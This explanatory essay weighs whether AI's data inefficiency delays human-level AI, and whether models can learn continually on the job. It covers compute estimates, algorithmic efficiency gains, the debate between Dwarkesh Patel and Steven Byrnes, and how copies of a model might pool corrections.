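The third premise is weaker, because computation can replace some experience. BBF matched the Atari tester after two hours of play by learning more from each action. Brains may do something similar. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ operations by age 13, while hearing at most 100 million words. That is 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per word, more than 800 times as many as Llama 3 used in training. Much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving, so the ratio exaggerates the difference for language. Still, people's apparent ability to learn from little data could come partly from doing far more computation on it.

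Sceptics answer that computation is running short too. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. Such an estimate holds only if the methods stay about as inefficient as they are now, so it depends on the fourth premise.

That premise has the worst record. MEME needed 200 times less play than its predecessor, and the best models' efficiency at choosing research experiments has been doubling every three months. Cotra's forecast date was too late, largely because Cotra expected algorithms to improve slowly. In late 2025, sceptics were still arguing that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. Months later, AI began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Some evidence does support the premise. Most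 measured gains have reduced the computation needed rather than the data, and BabyLM's best scores at 100 million words have barely risen since 2024.

The argument from inefficiency therefore succeeds for a limited class of work, in which experience is private, slow to arrive or soon out of date, and general knowledge doesn't help much. The definition of "human-level AI" determines how much such work delays it. A small amount can delay HLMI for a long time, whereas Cotra's parity requires only AI research, which produces plenty of records and many quick results. A person could consistently accept the whole argument and expect parity soon and HLMI decades later.

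### Can a model learn on the job?

Since 2025, much of this dispute has concerned continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its parameters from experience after its release. Most chatbots' parameters stay fixed after release, and whatever they pick up during a task is kept in their working text or in saved notes.

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that learning on the job is important because employees become valuable by absorbing context and correcting small mistakes over months, while a model begins each job at about the same level. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He expected AI to match people at learning white-collar work on the job around 2032, later than many in the industry expected AGI.

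Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitating people can't produce such a learner. A model can copy what an expert does at a given moment without acquiring the process that turned a novice into that expert. Byrnes also doubts that developers can add the process after pretraining, though he left this outside his main argument.

Readers at Astral Codex Ten debated how much follows from this, though neither side could cite a demonstration. One objection was that leading models no longer learn only by imitation, because reinforcement learning changes their parameters in response to their own successes. Developers then choose to freeze those parameters. They also release new models every few months, so a model that kept learning might soon be obsolete. Each corporate customer would need a separate copy and would have to restart its learning with every upgrade. On this view, continual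 learning is absent mostly for commercial reasons, and companies would pursue it harder if their current approach stopped working. A defender of Byrnes replied that models need a different design from the start, so more reinforcement learning won't help.

A model that could learn on the job might still learn too slowly to be useful. One reader imagined an AI that needs 100 times as much repetition as a person. It would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where a new employee needs five to ten, and a manager might have to correct the same mistake 200 times, which no manager would tolerate.

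Copies of the AI could share their lessons, though. If 1,000 copies work in similar jobs and each receives one correction a week, they collect 200 corrections every working day. In a common job such as customer support, an AI that learns slowly could then improve faster than any employee. Sharing helps less when companies keep their data private or few copies do the same job.

People also disagree about whether AI needs continual learning to transform the economy or become dangerous. One reader thought that an AI that depends on people to teach it new tasks could automate 90% of intellectual work but couldn't improve itself without them. Others replied that automating 90% of such work would be disruptive enough, and asked why weaknesses in a few obscure tasks should stop an AI from doing AI research. TasteVal's results support the second group for short projects, since frozen models outperformed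 the best expert attempts over 40 hours by keeping track of their own results. They don't show whether frozen models could run a year-long research programme, where early failures should change how a researcher approaches everything later.

A fairer test would give an AI and a new employee the same unfamiliar job, colleagues and feedback for several months, and compare how quickly each improves. The main measurements so far, such as ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal, cover only minutes or hours of work.
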